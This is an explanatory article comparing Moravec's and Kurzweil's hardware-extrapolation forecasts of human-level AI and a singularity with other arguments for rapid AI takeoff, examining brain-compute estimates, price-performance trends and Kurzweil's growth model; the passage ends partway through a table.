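# Hardware-based singularity forecasts by Moravec and Kurzweil, compared with other arguments for rapid AI takeoff

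## What the forecasts claim and how they can be compared

A technological singularity is a hypothetical period in which machines more intelligent than people drive technical progress, and progress becomes so fast that past experience no longer helps predict what comes next. Two of the best-known forecasts come from Hans Moravec, a roboticist, and Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist. Both plotted how much computing power a fixed sum of money had bought as hardware improved over past decades, then extended the curve to estimate when an affordable machine would match the human brain. Moravec estimated that this would happen in the 2020s, while Kurzweil predicted human-level machine intelligence in about 2029 and the singularity in 2045.

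Other people expect very rapid AI progress for reasons that don't depend on that curve. The statistician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine cleverer than any person could design a still cleverer one. Later writers have pointed to the ease of copying a digital worker, to past jumps in the growth of the world economy, or to AI systems that do AI research. One can accept any of these arguments and reject the rest. They differ most on whether faster and cheaper computers, with no better software and no bigger budgets, would bring rapid gains in what machines can do.

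### Four claims inside one forecast

Singularity forecasts tend to run together four claims:

1. By some date, a computer as powerful as the human brain exists at an affordable price.
2. By the same date, the software exists that makes such a computer think about as well as a person.
3. Human-level AI therefore arrives by that date.
4. Once it has arrived, AI progresses rapidly to far beyond the human level.

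Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, touched on all four in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the essay that brought the word "singularity" into wide use. He pointed to decades of steady improvement in hardware and, largely because of that trend, wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence appeared before 2005 or after 2030. He was more cautious about software. He thought writing it would probably involve many false starts, so self-aware machines would come only after hardware had become substantially more powerful than the brain. His argument for rapid progress afterwards was an analogy with evolution and did not use the hardware trend. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection allows, while humans can try out possibilities in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge expected machines that run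 such simulations much faster to open a similar gap between themselves and humans.

The hardware claim, which looks like the safest of the four, depends on an estimate of how much computing the brain does. Vinge described a workshop held by the company Thinking Machines in August 1992, where a minority of participants put the largest computers of the day within a factor of a thousand of the brain. Most agreed with Moravec that parity was ten to forty years away. Another minority suspected that single neurons compute far more than people generally believed, in which case the gap might be as large as a factor of ten billion. If computing speed doubles every two years, a thousandfold gap closes in about 20 years and a ten-billionfold gap in about 66, so two forecasters who agree on the doubling time can still differ by 46 years on the date of parity. Vinge took the pessimistic case seriously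 and imagined hardware levelling off in the early 2000s because engineers could not automate the design of ever more complex chips, leaving the world with some very powerful computers that would never "wake up".

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) judged from the history of AI that software was the biggest bottleneck, because researchers had to find the right algorithms and he thought nobody had come close. He concluded that extrapolating hardware was not a good guide to dates. His pessimism about algorithms is dated, since he wrote shortly before neural networks began their long run of successes, but predicting the date of human-level AI from hardware still requires some further reason to think that the software will be ready.

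Chalmers also shows that a person's timeline (a forecast of when a given level of AI arrives) reveals little about the takeoff they expect, meaning the passage from roughly human-level AI to far superhuman AI. He said he would be surprised by human-level AI within three decades. Yet he thought it not unreasonable to expect that, within years of surpassing the most intelligent human, machines would be as far above that person as the person is above a mouse. These views are consistent because he used separate premises to defend the arrival of human-level AI and the later advance beyond it.

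Predicting when machines will reach the human level does not settle how fast AI will progress afterwards. A machine that has just reached that level can do roughly what one researcher can do, and adding one researcher to many thousands changes almost nothing. An argument for rapid progress from there needs a further premise. Perhaps the machine can be run cheaply in enormous numbers, or much faster than a brain, or perhaps each improvement makes the next one easier to find by more than the remaining problems grow harder. The hardware curve has some bearing on numbers and speed, since cheaper computers allow more and faster copies, but it does not show how much progress the extra effort would produce.

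AISafety.info, a site that explains the vocabulary of AI safety, points out that a "hard" takeoff, meaning a quick and sudden one, does not require AI systems to improve themselves, and that self-improvement could begin gradually. It gives the example of the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who predicts a slow takeoff, by which he means a continuous one that eventually becomes very fast. He still considers an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems build better AI systems that do the same in turn, "very likely".

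### Two claims about hardware

The claim that hardware will bring advanced AI has two versions. The hardware-alone claim is that better hardware brings rapid capability gains even if software, research effort and spending stay the same. The weaker hardware-pacing claim is that programmers still have to develop the needed software, but that it follows once enough hardware is available, so the arrival date depends on hardware. A forecaster needs only the weaker claim to estimate when advanced AI will arrive from when enough hardware will be available.

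Vinge offered a thought experiment against the stronger claim. He called a mind that is equivalent to a human's but much faster "weak superhumanity", and asked whether a dog's mind running at very high speed would gain any human insight from a thousand years of a dog's life. He allowed that the result might be different if someone cleverly rewired the dog's mind first, but that would be a change of software.

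The comparison to a sped-up dog is weaker for programs that learn. Even with a fixed training method, more computation and data can produce a better system as well as a faster one. *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard from the research institute Epoch AI, which measures AI progress, attributes most of the recent advance to scale: training with more compute, power and data has consistently led to better performance. The hardware-alone claim is therefore worth testing, although this scaling also required much more spending each year.

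The cleanest test of the hardware-alone claim is to run an old program on a new machine and measure how much better it performs. One can also run a new program on an old machine. Large gains there would count against hardware alone as an account of past progress, but not against the hardware-pacing claim, because its defender can reply that programmers found the better methods only by trying many ideas on fast computers. Testing hardware-pacing requires checking whether the software appeared soon after the hardware became sufficient or decades later, and whether researchers with more computing power found better methods sooner. This makes hardware-pacing harder to refute, which is partly a weakness, because a forecaster who accepts a lag of any length between hardware and software has not predicted a date.

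### Moore's law, price-performance and effective compute

Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, observed in 1965 that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year. In 1975 he revised the pace to a doubling about every two years. Moore's law is an observed trend in how many transistors manufacturers fit on a chip. Forecasts like Moravec's and Kurzweil's depend instead on price-performance, the computing speed that an inflation-adjusted dollar buys. Denser chips usually raise price-performance, but so do designs suited to one kind of calculation, and a manufacturer with few competitors can keep part of the gain as profit.

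Epoch AI estimates that the price-performance of AI chips grew by about 49% a year from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, with a plausible range of 36% to 66%. At 49% a year, it doubles every 1.7 years. Price-performance rose by only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Epoch uses the peak speeds on manufacturers' specification sheets, and real workloads can run much slower.

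Cheaper computing is one of three ways to get more out of a training run, the long calculation that produces an AI model. The others are to spend more and to use better methods. Algorithmic efficiency measures the methods: it rises when a program needs less compute to reach the same level of performance. Multiplying the three together gives effective compute:

effective compute = price-performance × spending × algorithmic efficiency

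The product of price-performance and spending is physical compute, for a run of fixed length. Algorithmic efficiency is a pure number that stands at 1 in whatever base year one chooses. Take an imaginary laboratory, with invented figures throughout:

| | Base year | Six years later | Growth | Doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price-performance (units of compute per dollar) | 1 | 4 | 4× | 2 |
| Spending | $10 million | $80 million | 8× | 3 |
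| Physical compute (units) | 10 million | 320 million | 32× | 5 |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1 | 8 | 8× | 3 |
| Effective compute (units) | 10 million | 2,560 million | 256× | 8 |

The factors multiply, so the fair way to compare their contributions is to count doublings. Hardware accounts for two of the eight. If the laboratory had kept its budget and methods fixed, it would have ended with 4 times its original effective compute instead of 256 times. A curve of computing power per fixed sum of money shows only that fourfold gain, and the hardware-alone claim can be based only on that gain.

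Real figures follow a similar pattern. According to Epoch AI, the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about 5-fold a year since 2020, while the cost of training has grown about 3.5-fold a year. Multiplying 3.5 by the 1.49 for price-performance gives 5.2, which is close to the growth in compute, although the periods do not quite match. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites estimates of about 3-fold a year for algorithmic efficiency and about 1.3-fold for hardware. *The Price of Progress* (2025) also estimates roughly 3-fold for algorithms, but uses a different method. It measures how fast the price of a given benchmark performance fell for models that anyone can download, divides out the fall in hardware prices, and attributes the remainder to algorithms. That remainder can also include other things that made the models cheaper,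 so the agreement between the two estimates is somewhat weaker evidence than it appears.

A harder problem is that the factors are not independent. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) starts from earlier estimates that, over ten years, better algorithms increased compute efficiency more than 10,000-fold while raw compute grew 10-million-fold. It argues that some innovations save compute only at large scale, and that the measured rate of software progress depends strongly on which older algorithm is used as the reference. If this is right, some gains that the accounts credit to software would have been out of reach without the growth in compute. That would support the hardware-pacing claim but not the hardware-alone claim, because people still had to invent the methods, and because raw compute grew through larger budgets as well as better chips.

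Effective compute is also only an input to AI capability. Epoch AI's index of model capabilities has risen linearly, by about 14 points a year, since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, while training compute has grown exponentially. The index's makers partly choose its scale, so the linear trend is weak evidence of how fast ability is growing. Still, a forecast that infers explosive growth in ability from exponential growth in computing needs a further argument for that step.

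### Accelerating change, event horizon, intelligence explosion

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, classified ideas about the singularity differently in a short essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's blog (2007). He sorted them into three schools and gave each a core claim and a bolder "strong claim".

Kurzweil belongs to the school of accelerating change, which holds that technological change speeds up because each advance helps produce further advances. On this view, people underestimate future change because they expect about as much as they have seen in their own lifetimes. The strong version adds that technology follows smooth, typically exponential curves, so forecasters can predict fairly precisely when new inventions, including AI, will arrive.

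Vinge's event horizon school argues that human brains have produced all social and technological progress so far, so once technology improves on human intelligence, the future will be different in kind and much stranger than most science fiction. Its strong claim is that nobody can predict anything beyond that point, because predicting what a superior mind will do requires being as intelligent as that mind. For example, a person would have to play chess at Deep Blue's level to know where that computer would move.

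Yudkowsky placed himself and Good in the intelligence explosion school. Its basic claim is that intelligence is the source of technology, so a technology that improves intelligence creates a feedback loop. The strong claim adds that, as in a nuclear chain reaction, each improvement triggers on average more than one further improvement of similar size. Progress would then move at the speed of transistors instead of neurons, and would produce minds orders of magnitude more powerful than human ones before it reached physical limits.

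Yudkowsky thought that the three core claims support one another but that the strong claims tend to contradict one another. His example is a forecaster who extends Moore's law past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to predict what 2099 will be like. On the strong event-horizon view, this forecaster is trying to outguess a superior mind. On the strong intelligence-explosion view, Moore's law is far too slow, because humans no longer design the chips. These two views are also hard to reconcile, because the intelligence-explosion view predicts a rush to the physical limits, which is a prediction about what lies past the horizon.

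This objection applies only to the part of a forecast that lies beyond human-level AI, so it does not affect a curve that stops at human-level hardware in the 2020s. It could undermine Kurzweil's forecast for the sixteen years between human-level AI in 2029 and the singularity in 2045, because machines at or above the human level would already be working on the technologies whose curves he extends.

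Some writers don't fit neatly into one school. Vinge used a hardware trend to predict when superhuman intelligence would arrive, as an advocate of accelerating change would, but he also quoted Good at length and credited him with capturing "the essence of the runaway". Chalmers reserved the word "singularity" for Good's intelligence explosion, and considered vaguer talk of ever faster change with unpredictable consequences a loose use of the term.

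The loose use has since spread. In *Welcome to the singularity*, Kahn (2026) reported in Fortune that Elon Musk, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Anthropic's Jack Clark had all said in 2026 that the singularity had begun. But Clark meant that AI was speeding up science beyond the pace people can easily follow. The payments company Stripe (2026), which dated the event to January 1st, meant an inflection in trends such as the founding of new firms. Kahn allowed that whether the singularity has arrived "may be a matter of interpretation".

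## Moravec: from the retina to human-level computers in the 2020s

Hans Moravec worked on robot vision, first at Stanford and then at Carnegie Mellon University, where computers took hours to analyse images that people take in at a glance. His forecast began as an attempt to measure that gap. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), Moravec estimated how much computing a program needs to do the job of one small piece of nervous tissue, then scaled the estimate up to the whole brain.

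The tissue was the retina, the thin layer of nerve cells at the back of the eye. Besides sensing light, it picks out edges and movement, and about a million nerve fibres carry the results to the brain. Moravec estimated that it processes about ten images a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement in comparable video, so matching the retina takes

1,000,000 detections × 100 instructions × 10 per second = 1 billion instructions per second

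or 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second). The brain has about 100,000 times the retina's volume, which gives

1,000 MIPS × 100,000 = 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions per second.

Moravec thought the chess computer Deep Blue supported this figure, since it matched the world champion with about a thirtieth of that power.

The retina estimate does not depend on a theory of how neurons compute, because it compares what the retina does with what a program does. When one reader objected that neurons contain complicated internal machinery, Moravec replied that his method already counts whatever that machinery contributes, unless the retina produces results that nobody yet suspects. Scaling the estimate up to the whole brain is much less reliable, because it assumes that the rest of the brain does as much computing per cubic centimetre as the retina.

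In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), Anders Sandberg doubted this because the retina is a flat, highly optimised sheet, while the cortex is a dense three-dimensional network. He also preferred to count neurons. By that measure the brain is only 1,000 to 10,000 times as large as the retina, which would lower the requirement to between 1 million and 10 million MIPS. But his separate estimate, based on the signals passing between groups of cortical neurons, was 10 billion MIPS. Moravec defended using volume, arguing that one big neuron with thousands of connections might do the work of fifty small ones. He admitted that the retina could be more or less efficient than average tissue.

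Moravec asked when about $1,000 would buy 100 million MIPS, since a machine that does what people do makes economic sense only if it costs less than they do. In *Power and Presence*, a preview of his book *Robot*, Moravec (1998) reported that personal computers had passed 100 MIPS by 1997. That left a millionfold gap, or 20 doublings. Computing power per dollar had doubled every two years until about 1980, every 18 months in the 1980s, and every year by the late 1990s. Twenty doublings from 1997 end in 2037 at the slowest of these rates, in 2027 at the middle one and in 2017 at the fastest. Moravec predicted that home computers would reach 100 million MIPS before 2030, so he didn't need the pace of the 1990s to last. A crude estimate of the brain's computing power can still give a useful date, because at 18 months per doubling a tenfold error shifts the answer by only five years.

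### Earlier versions, and the argument with McCarthy

Moravec had been making such forecasts since the 1970s. *Robot Predictions Evolution* (Moravec, 2004) describes how they changed, and his 1976 essay adds one more step to that history.

| Year | Computing needed | Basis of the estimate | Machine and date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 10¹² operations per second | Switching operations in brains and circuits | A million linked chips, for a few billion dollars, in about ten years |
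| 1976 | About a million PDP-10 computers, or roughly 10¹² instructions per second | The visual system, and separately the number of neurons | $1 million of processors, about 1986 |
| 1988 (*Mind Children*) | 10¹³ operations per second | The retina, scaled by neuron count | A $10,000 computer, about 2020 or 2030 |
| 1998 (*Robot*) | 10¹⁴ operations per second | The retina, scaled by volume | A $1,000 computer, before 2030 |

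The requirement rose a hundredfold over these years, but this explains only part of the forty-year slip in the date. In 1974 Moravec assumed a national effort on the scale of the Apollo programme. By the end of the 1970s he hoped instead for the kind of money that weapons laboratories spent, and by the mid-1980s he was waiting for ordinary computers to become cheap enough. In 1976 he had also assumed that the price of computing would fall a thousandfold in ten years. Between 1988 and 1998 the requirement rose tenfold and the budget fell tenfold, but the date hardly moved because new data showed prices falling faster than before.

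Moravec (1976), in *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE*, argued that AI researchers were wasting their effort on clever shortcuts because their machines were about a million times too slow. He estimated that human vision applies 10,000 simple operations, such as sharpening edges, to a million-point image every second. The PDP-10, then the standard computer in AI laboratories, took at least 160 seconds to apply one such operation. He wrote that "with enough power anything will fly", and compared AI researchers to the inventors who struggled for years to achieve flight with weak engines.

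Moravec's adviser at Stanford was John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, who believed that existing computers were fast enough and that the field lacked ideas. McCarthy's *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976) disputed the essay, arguing that current ideas might fail to produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times more processing power, and that current computers might achieve it if someone programmed them well enough.

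McCarthy also proposed a test of Moravec's claim that there were brute-force solutions that lacked only speed. If the claim were true, someone should be able to demonstrate such a solution by letting it run slowly on a still photograph. By Moravec's own numbers, a PDP-10 could fully process a single picture in 160,000 seconds, a little under two days, and a newer model could do it in about nine hours.

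This is a strong argument against the hardware-alone claim. Apart from limits of memory, a slow computer can do whatever a fast one can, only later, so a vision program that works well on a fast machine should also work well on a slow one. Moravec's essay contains a partial answer, that faster machines let researchers try competing methods and learn from the results. Someone who waits two days for each picture can't run many experiments. But that supports the hardware-pacing claim, which McCarthy half accepted when he wrote that the shortest path to AI "may well include" the millionfold increase. He kept his main view for decades. In *What is artificial intelligence?*, last revised in 2007, he still thought that the computers of thirty years earlier had been fast enough "if only we knew how to program them".

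### Thirty years at one MIPS

By 1998 Moravec had a historical argument that hardware sets the pace of AI progress. Critics pointed out that AI had made little progress in half a century, while computers had improved enormously. Moravec replied that AI researchers had not been able to use that improvement. General computing power grew 100,000-fold between 1960 and 1990, but the power available to a typical AI program stayed at about 1 MIPS.

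Moravec attributes this to AI laboratories spending less on each computer. They used $10 million supercomputers in the mid-1960s, $1 million machines in the 1970s, $100,000 minicomputers in the early 1980s and $10,000 workstations later in that decade. The price of computing power fell about as fast, so each new generation of computers was cheaper but no faster. After 1990 the price of a researcher's computer stopped falling and its speed doubled every year, reaching 30 MIPS by 1994 and 500 by 1998.

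Programs then began to read print and recognise speech, and robot vehicles drove across whole countries. In 1996 a theorem prover called EQP settled an algebra conjecture that mathematicians had been unable to resolve for sixty years. It ran for five weeks on a 50-MIPS computer; at 1 MIPS the same run would have taken almost five years. For vision, Moravec wrote that 1 MIPS was enough to track a white line, 10 MIPS to follow a complicated grey patch, and 100 MIPS to follow a road.

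This is good evidence that slow hardware had held back some kinds of AI. It is weaker evidence that faster hardware alone produced the progress, because other things changed in the same decade, including a shift from hand-written rules to learning. In the late 1980s, programs for reading print relied on hand-designed feature detectors, while later ones learned typefaces from examples. Sphinx II, a speech recogniser that a Carnegie Mellon group demonstrated in 1992, learned from hundreds of hours of recordings by thousands of volunteers. Moravec saw this shift as a consequence of faster machines, since bigger programs have too many settings for a programmer to adjust by hand. That is plausible, but people still had to invent the learning methods and collect the recordings.

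*Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* (Moravec, 2000) reports that in 1992 Moravec's own laboratory found programming tricks that cut the computation needed to build three-dimensional maps a hundredfold. Robots' computers sped up about a thousandfold over the whole decade. The tricks contributed between six and seven doublings and the hardware ten, so hardware, measured this way, accounts for about 60% of the combined gain on this task. One example can't represent the field, but faster chips alone don't explain the improvement in robots' maps.

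In the *Peer Commentary*, the economist Robin Hanson also objected that Moravec took his examples from chess, vision, speech and handwriting, fields that many AI researchers had avoided because they thought processor speed held them back. Those researchers had chosen problems they believed were limited by a program's knowledge instead. If they were right, there was no reason to expect progress on those problems to keep pace with computer speed. Moravec thought they had made "a giant mistake" by copying only conscious reasoning, when most human intelligence is unconscious and needs both fast computers and huge amounts of accumulated knowledge. He didn't explain why that knowledge would accumulate as fast as hardware improved.

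Hanson also asked whether the argument meant that funders should dismiss most researchers and give the rest supercomputers. Moravec responded with a simple model in which a thousand researchers with ordinary workstations get machines of human-level power in year 20. If funders keep only ten of them and spend the savings on supercomputers, those ten get that power in year 14. But he doubted that ten people could do enough trial and error in 14 years, since many discoveries depend on luck and "luck depends on having enough lottery tickets". He also conceded that if a few researchers suddenly received 100 trillion operations per second, other bottlenecks would appear. Progress in his model therefore depends on both hardware and many attempts at writing software, but his curve measures only the hardware.

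Moravec expected the software to follow the hardware because natural selection had already produced human intelligence through small steps, each useful to the animal, and by his estimate through no more than about 10¹⁸ trials. He argued that engineers can follow a similar path, with working brains to copy from. He also compared the memory of large computers with the size of the largest nervous systems in the fossil record, and found that computers grew about as much in ten years as nervous systems had in a hundred million. These arguments give some reason to think that a path exists, but they don't establish how fast engineers will follow it, because the comparison matches bits of memory to neurons, which are both measures of hardware.

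### The flooded landscape

Moravec pictured human abilities as a landscape slowly being flooded by computing power. Arithmetic and rote memorisation are the lowlands, chess and theorem proving are the foothills, and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction are the highest peaks. By 1998 the water had reached the foothills. It had covered the lowlands half a century earlier, when computers replaced human calculators and record clerks. Moravec expected it to cover the peaks within another half century if it kept rising at the same rate.

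The heights reflect how hard a task is for a computer, which can differ greatly from how hard it feels to a person. Seeing and moving evolved over hundreds of millions of years, so people do both with little effort, while arithmetic is a recent and awkward use of the brain.

The picture implies gradual change because machines overtake people at one task after another. AI does not pass "the human level" at a single moment, since it is far above that level at some tasks while still far below it at others. Change remains gradual even with exponential growth in computing if each new task needs some multiple of the power the last one needed. Moravec's plan for robots followed this pattern, starting with 5,000 MIPS for a lizard-like robot and rising to 100,000 for one like a mouse, 5 million for a monkey and 100 million for a human, with a period of commercial use at each stage.

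Change could still be sudden if many peaks have nearly the same height, or if the water rises faster once machines take over the research. The image leaves out that kind of feedback, but elsewhere Moravec expected computers to do more and more of the work of designing robots, and he saw this as one reason progress would stay exponential. He also thought that machines of human ability could displace people "rather quickly". He based that conclusion on robots doing the same work better and more cheaply, not on his hardware curve.

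### How much computing the brain does

The most thorough later estimate of the brain's computing power is Joseph Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy that drew on conversations with more than 30 experts. Carlsmith used floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s), where each operation is one piece of arithmetic on two numbers. He found it plausible that between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ FLOP/s is enough to match the brain at its tasks, and more likely than not that 10¹⁵ is enough. He gave less than a 10% chance that more than 10²¹ is needed. If one instruction counts as one FLOP, Moravec's 10¹⁴ is near the lower end of the plausible range.

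The range is so wide because nobody knows how much of a neuron's detail matters. Carlsmith calculated what it would cost to model the "decision" to fire in each of 100 billion neurons at different levels of detail:

| Model of a neuron's firing | FLOP per time step | Time step | FLOP/s for the whole brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple unit from an artificial neural network | 1 | 10 milliseconds | 10¹³ |
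| Izhikevich model, which reproduces many known firing patterns | 13 | 1 millisecond | about 10¹⁵ |
| Hodgkin-Huxley model, which follows the flow of ions | 120 | 0.1 millisecond | about 10¹⁷ |
| Deep neural network trained to imitate one detailed neuron | 10 million | 1 millisecond | about 10²¹ |

A more detailed biophysical model would bring the total to perhaps 10²⁴. Neuroscientists have not agreed on which of these models is detailed enough. Some start from simple models and want proof that a brain needs more, while others want proof before they leave out any of the biology.

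Carlsmith gave little weight to estimates that scale up from the retina because, much as Sandberg argued, the rest of the brain may work differently. Some recent neural-network models of retinal cells also imply higher numbers than Moravec's, although Carlsmith considered them weak evidence. All of Carlsmith's figures describe computing power that would be enough with the right software, and a cleverly designed program might need much less. Without the right software, even plenty of computing power is no help. The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986. When Carlsmith wrote, nobody had built a simulation that behaves like the real worm across a wide range of situations, and lack of computing power did not seem to be the main obstacle.

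### What $1,000 buys in 2026

Carlsmith noted that in 2020 Nvidia's V100, a data-centre chip, performed about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s and cost about $10,000, which is 10¹³ FLOP/s per $1,000. If price-performance has since grown at Epoch AI's rate of 49% a year, $1,000 buys about 11 times as much in 2026, or roughly 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. Epoch's plausible range for the growth rate gives 6 × 10¹³ to 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. This rough extrapolation uses the peak speed of one chip and excludes the rest of the computer, but it suggests that Moravec's hardware forecast has come true roughly on time.

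The match depends on treating a FLOP as an instruction. Instructions also include fetching data and choosing what to do next, whereas AI chips get their speed by doing the same arithmetic on many numbers at once. Counting the chip's full speed is fair for vision, because the retina repeats the same small calculation over a million points, but it is less fair for programs that keep branching. A desktop processor with 16 cores, each completing three instructions per cycle at 5 billion cycles a second, executes about 240,000 MIPS. By that measure, home computers are still about 400 times too slow to meet Moravec's target, a gap of about nine doublings.

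Home computers are further behind on memory. Moravec thought that a brain-like computer would need 100 million megabytes, one byte for each of the brain's 100 trillion connections, and he expected memory to keep pace with speed, as it always had. A home computer with 32 gigabytes has about a three-thousandth of that. Carlsmith, too, warned that FLOP/s alone can't show that a particular machine could match a brain, because a processor is of little use if it has to wait for data.

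The choice of brain estimate matters just as much. With Carlsmith's estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, a $1,000 machine in 2026 is about ten times too slow, and the gap would take about 6 years to close at Epoch's growth rate. With an estimate of 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, the machine is a thousand times too slow, and closing the gap would take about 17 years.

Moravec's figure also covers only running a mind, and training one takes far more computation. Carlsmith gives the example of an image classifier that uses about 10¹⁰ FLOP to label one picture but took about 10¹⁹ to train, a billion times as much. Moravec recognized this difference and expected manufacturers to train robots' software on supercomputers perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as a robot's own computer, then copy the result into every machine they sold. But his date marks when a household can afford to run the finished program, which could be much earlier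 or later than when a company can afford to produce it. Later forecasters therefore based their estimates on training compute.

### Which predictions came true

Moravec correctly predicted that learning would replace hand-written programs as computers grew more powerful, and that developers would train a system once on large machines and then distribute copies. He also rejected mid-1990s warnings that chip progress might end within a decade. Progress did continue, although not at the yearly doubling he saw in the late 1990s.

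Moravec's record on robots is mixed. He expected the first mass-market robots to be small vacuum cleaners that would find their own way around a home and return to a dock to recharge, and such machines did become common. He predicted that the next step, "perhaps by 2010", would be a person-sized robot with a 5,000-MIPS computer that owners could program for almost any simple chore, but no such robot was on the market in 2010. By Moravec's own estimate of the computing power needed, hardware was not the obstacle. High-end personal computers already had 1,000 MIPS in 2000, and even at the old pace of one doubling every two years, they would have passed 5,000 by 2005.

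Of Moravec's forecasts, this is the clearest test of the claim that hardware sets the pace of AI progress, and the claim did badly. Useful household robots may well need far more than 5,000 MIPS, particularly for training. But defending the claim that way means abandoning the conversion from animal brains to MIPS that produced his dates, including the date for the human brain.

Abilities also arrived in a different order than Moravec expected. In his plan, abstract reasoning came last because he thought symbols mean nothing to a machine until it can connect them to the physical world. Robots first had to learn to move around, manipulate objects and predict what people want. Language models skipped these stages and learned to hold conversations and write programs mostly from text. His landscape put social interaction among the highest peaks, alongside hand-eye coordination, yet machines became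 fluent in conversation while they still couldn't do ordinary housework. One likely reason is that the internet supplied an enormous amount of text but nothing comparable for physical skills. If so, the order depended partly on the supply of data, which a curve of computing power per dollar doesn't measure.

Moravec was less definite about when human-level AI would arrive than about when the hardware for it would. In the *Peer Commentary* he wrote of working patiently "towards AI around 2020". According to the subtitle of *Rise of the Robots*, his article for general readers, robots with computers that run 100 trillion instructions per second will start to rival human intelligence by 2050, about twenty years after he expected home computers to reach that speed.

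## Kurzweil: from computing per dollar to a singularity in 2045

Moravec's forecast stopped at a cheap computer as powerful as one brain. The inventor Ray Kurzweil extended a similar curve until the computers built each year would be a billion times as powerful as all human brains combined. He also had a theory of why the curve should keep rising.

Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, described technology as a continuation of biological evolution. He argued that each stage supplies better tools for building the next, which speeds up progress, and that success attracts more money, which speeds it up further. His main evidence was a plot of how many calculations per second (cps) $1,000 bought on 49 twentieth-century calculators and computers. By his reading, this figure doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by 2001. The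 trend ran through five technologies, from electromechanical calculators to integrated circuits, and Moore's law covered only the last of them.

Kurzweil also applied the law to technology as a whole. He held that the overall rate of progress doubles every decade, so the twenty-first century would bring about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of 2000. Applying each decade's final rate to the whole decade gives 10 × (2 + 4 + … + 1,024) = 20,460 years, while continuous doubling gives about 14,800. Neither number can be checked, because progress has no unit. The 2045 date, however, depends on computing per dollar, which can be measured.

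### The model behind the law

An appendix to Kurzweil's 2005 book, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, puts the theory into equations. V is computing speed per unit cost and W is the world's knowledge of how to build computers. Speed is proportional to knowledge, and computers in turn help people add to that knowledge:

V = c₁W

dW/dt = c₂V

Putting the first equation into the second gives dW/dt = c₁c₂W, so W = W₀e^(c₁c₂t). This is ordinary exponential growth, with a constant doubling time.

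To get acceleration, Kurzweil adds spending on computing, N, and assumes that it also grows exponentially, as N = c₃e^(c₄t). Knowledge now grows in proportion to speed times spending:

dW/dt = c₂NV = c₁c₂c₃e^(c₄t)W

Dividing by W and integrating from time 0 gives

W = W₀ exp[(c₁c₂c₃/c₄)(e^(c₄t) − 1)]

The appendix omits the −1 from the solution. This changes the result by a constant factor, which affects the meaning of W₀ but not the shape of the curve. Kurzweil is therefore right that his assumptions produce a double exponential, in which the growth rate itself grows exponentially. The closed form in his 2001 essay was wrong because it had the form (b^(ct))^(dt), which equals b^(cdt²), so its growth rate rises only linearly.

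In this model the growth rate of V is c₁c₂N, so hardware progress speeds up only if spending rises. With a constant budget, V has a fixed doubling time. The model has no variable for software or intelligence, since W covers only knowledge of how to build computers.

Kurzweil's own numbers show that something else is missing. He fitted this formula to the twentieth-century data:

cps per $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

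It has the same shape as the model's solution if spending grows by 1.2% a year, or 3.4-fold in a century. Yet he expected the world's annual spending on computing to rise about tenfold between 2005 and 2030. If the growth rate were proportional to spending, a tenfold rise would cut the doubling time from a year to about five weeks. The most likely explanation is that improvements get harder to find as the easy ones run out, so most of the extra money goes to keeping the pace steady.

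Kurzweil also considered a model with stronger feedback, in which knowledge grows at a rate equal to its square (dW/dt = W²) and becomes infinite at a finite date. He rejected it because matter and energy appear to be finite. His *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'* (2006) compares the singularity to the event horizon of a black hole, which is hard to see past, rather than to a point of infinity. A double exponential stays finite at every date, so the equations don't supply a date, and Kurzweil had to choose a level of computing power that would count as the singularity.

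### How the calculation reaches 2045

AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015), from a research group that studies AI timelines, reconstructs the argument of the book:

1. One brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁶ cps, so ten billion brains do 10²⁶.
2. In the early 2030s, $1,000 buys 10¹⁷ cps.
3. The world by then spends $10¹² a year on computing, which is a billion times $1,000. Each year's new hardware therefore adds 10²⁶ cps, as much as all human brains.
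4. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 alone buys 10²⁶ cps. Annual spending of $10¹² then buys 10³⁵, a billion times the capacity of all human brains.

Kurzweil places the singularity at the last step. To get there from the second step, computing per dollar would have to grow a billionfold within 12 to 15 years. That is 30 doublings, or one every five to six months.

His general statements about the trend don't support such a rate. In a Q&A on *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil wrote that information technologies double in power about every year, which multiplies their power by "a billion in thirty years". Thirty years from 2032 is 2062. In Big Think's *Ray Kurzweil Explains the Coming Singularity*, he allowed for some acceleration and said 25 years, which would still put the date in the late 2050s.

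Kurzweil's writings contain more favourable starting points. For the early 2030s, the book gives a range of 10²⁶ to 10²⁹ cps of new hardware a year, and the top of that range implies that $1,000 buys 10²⁰ cps. In the questions and answers, he predicts that $1,000 of computing will have a thousand times the power of a brain by 2030, or 10¹⁹ cps.

| What $1,000 buys at the start | Gain needed to reach 10²⁶ cps | Time allowed | Doubling time required |
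|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁷ cps in the early 2030s | 10⁹ | 12 to 15 years | 4.8 to 6.0 months |
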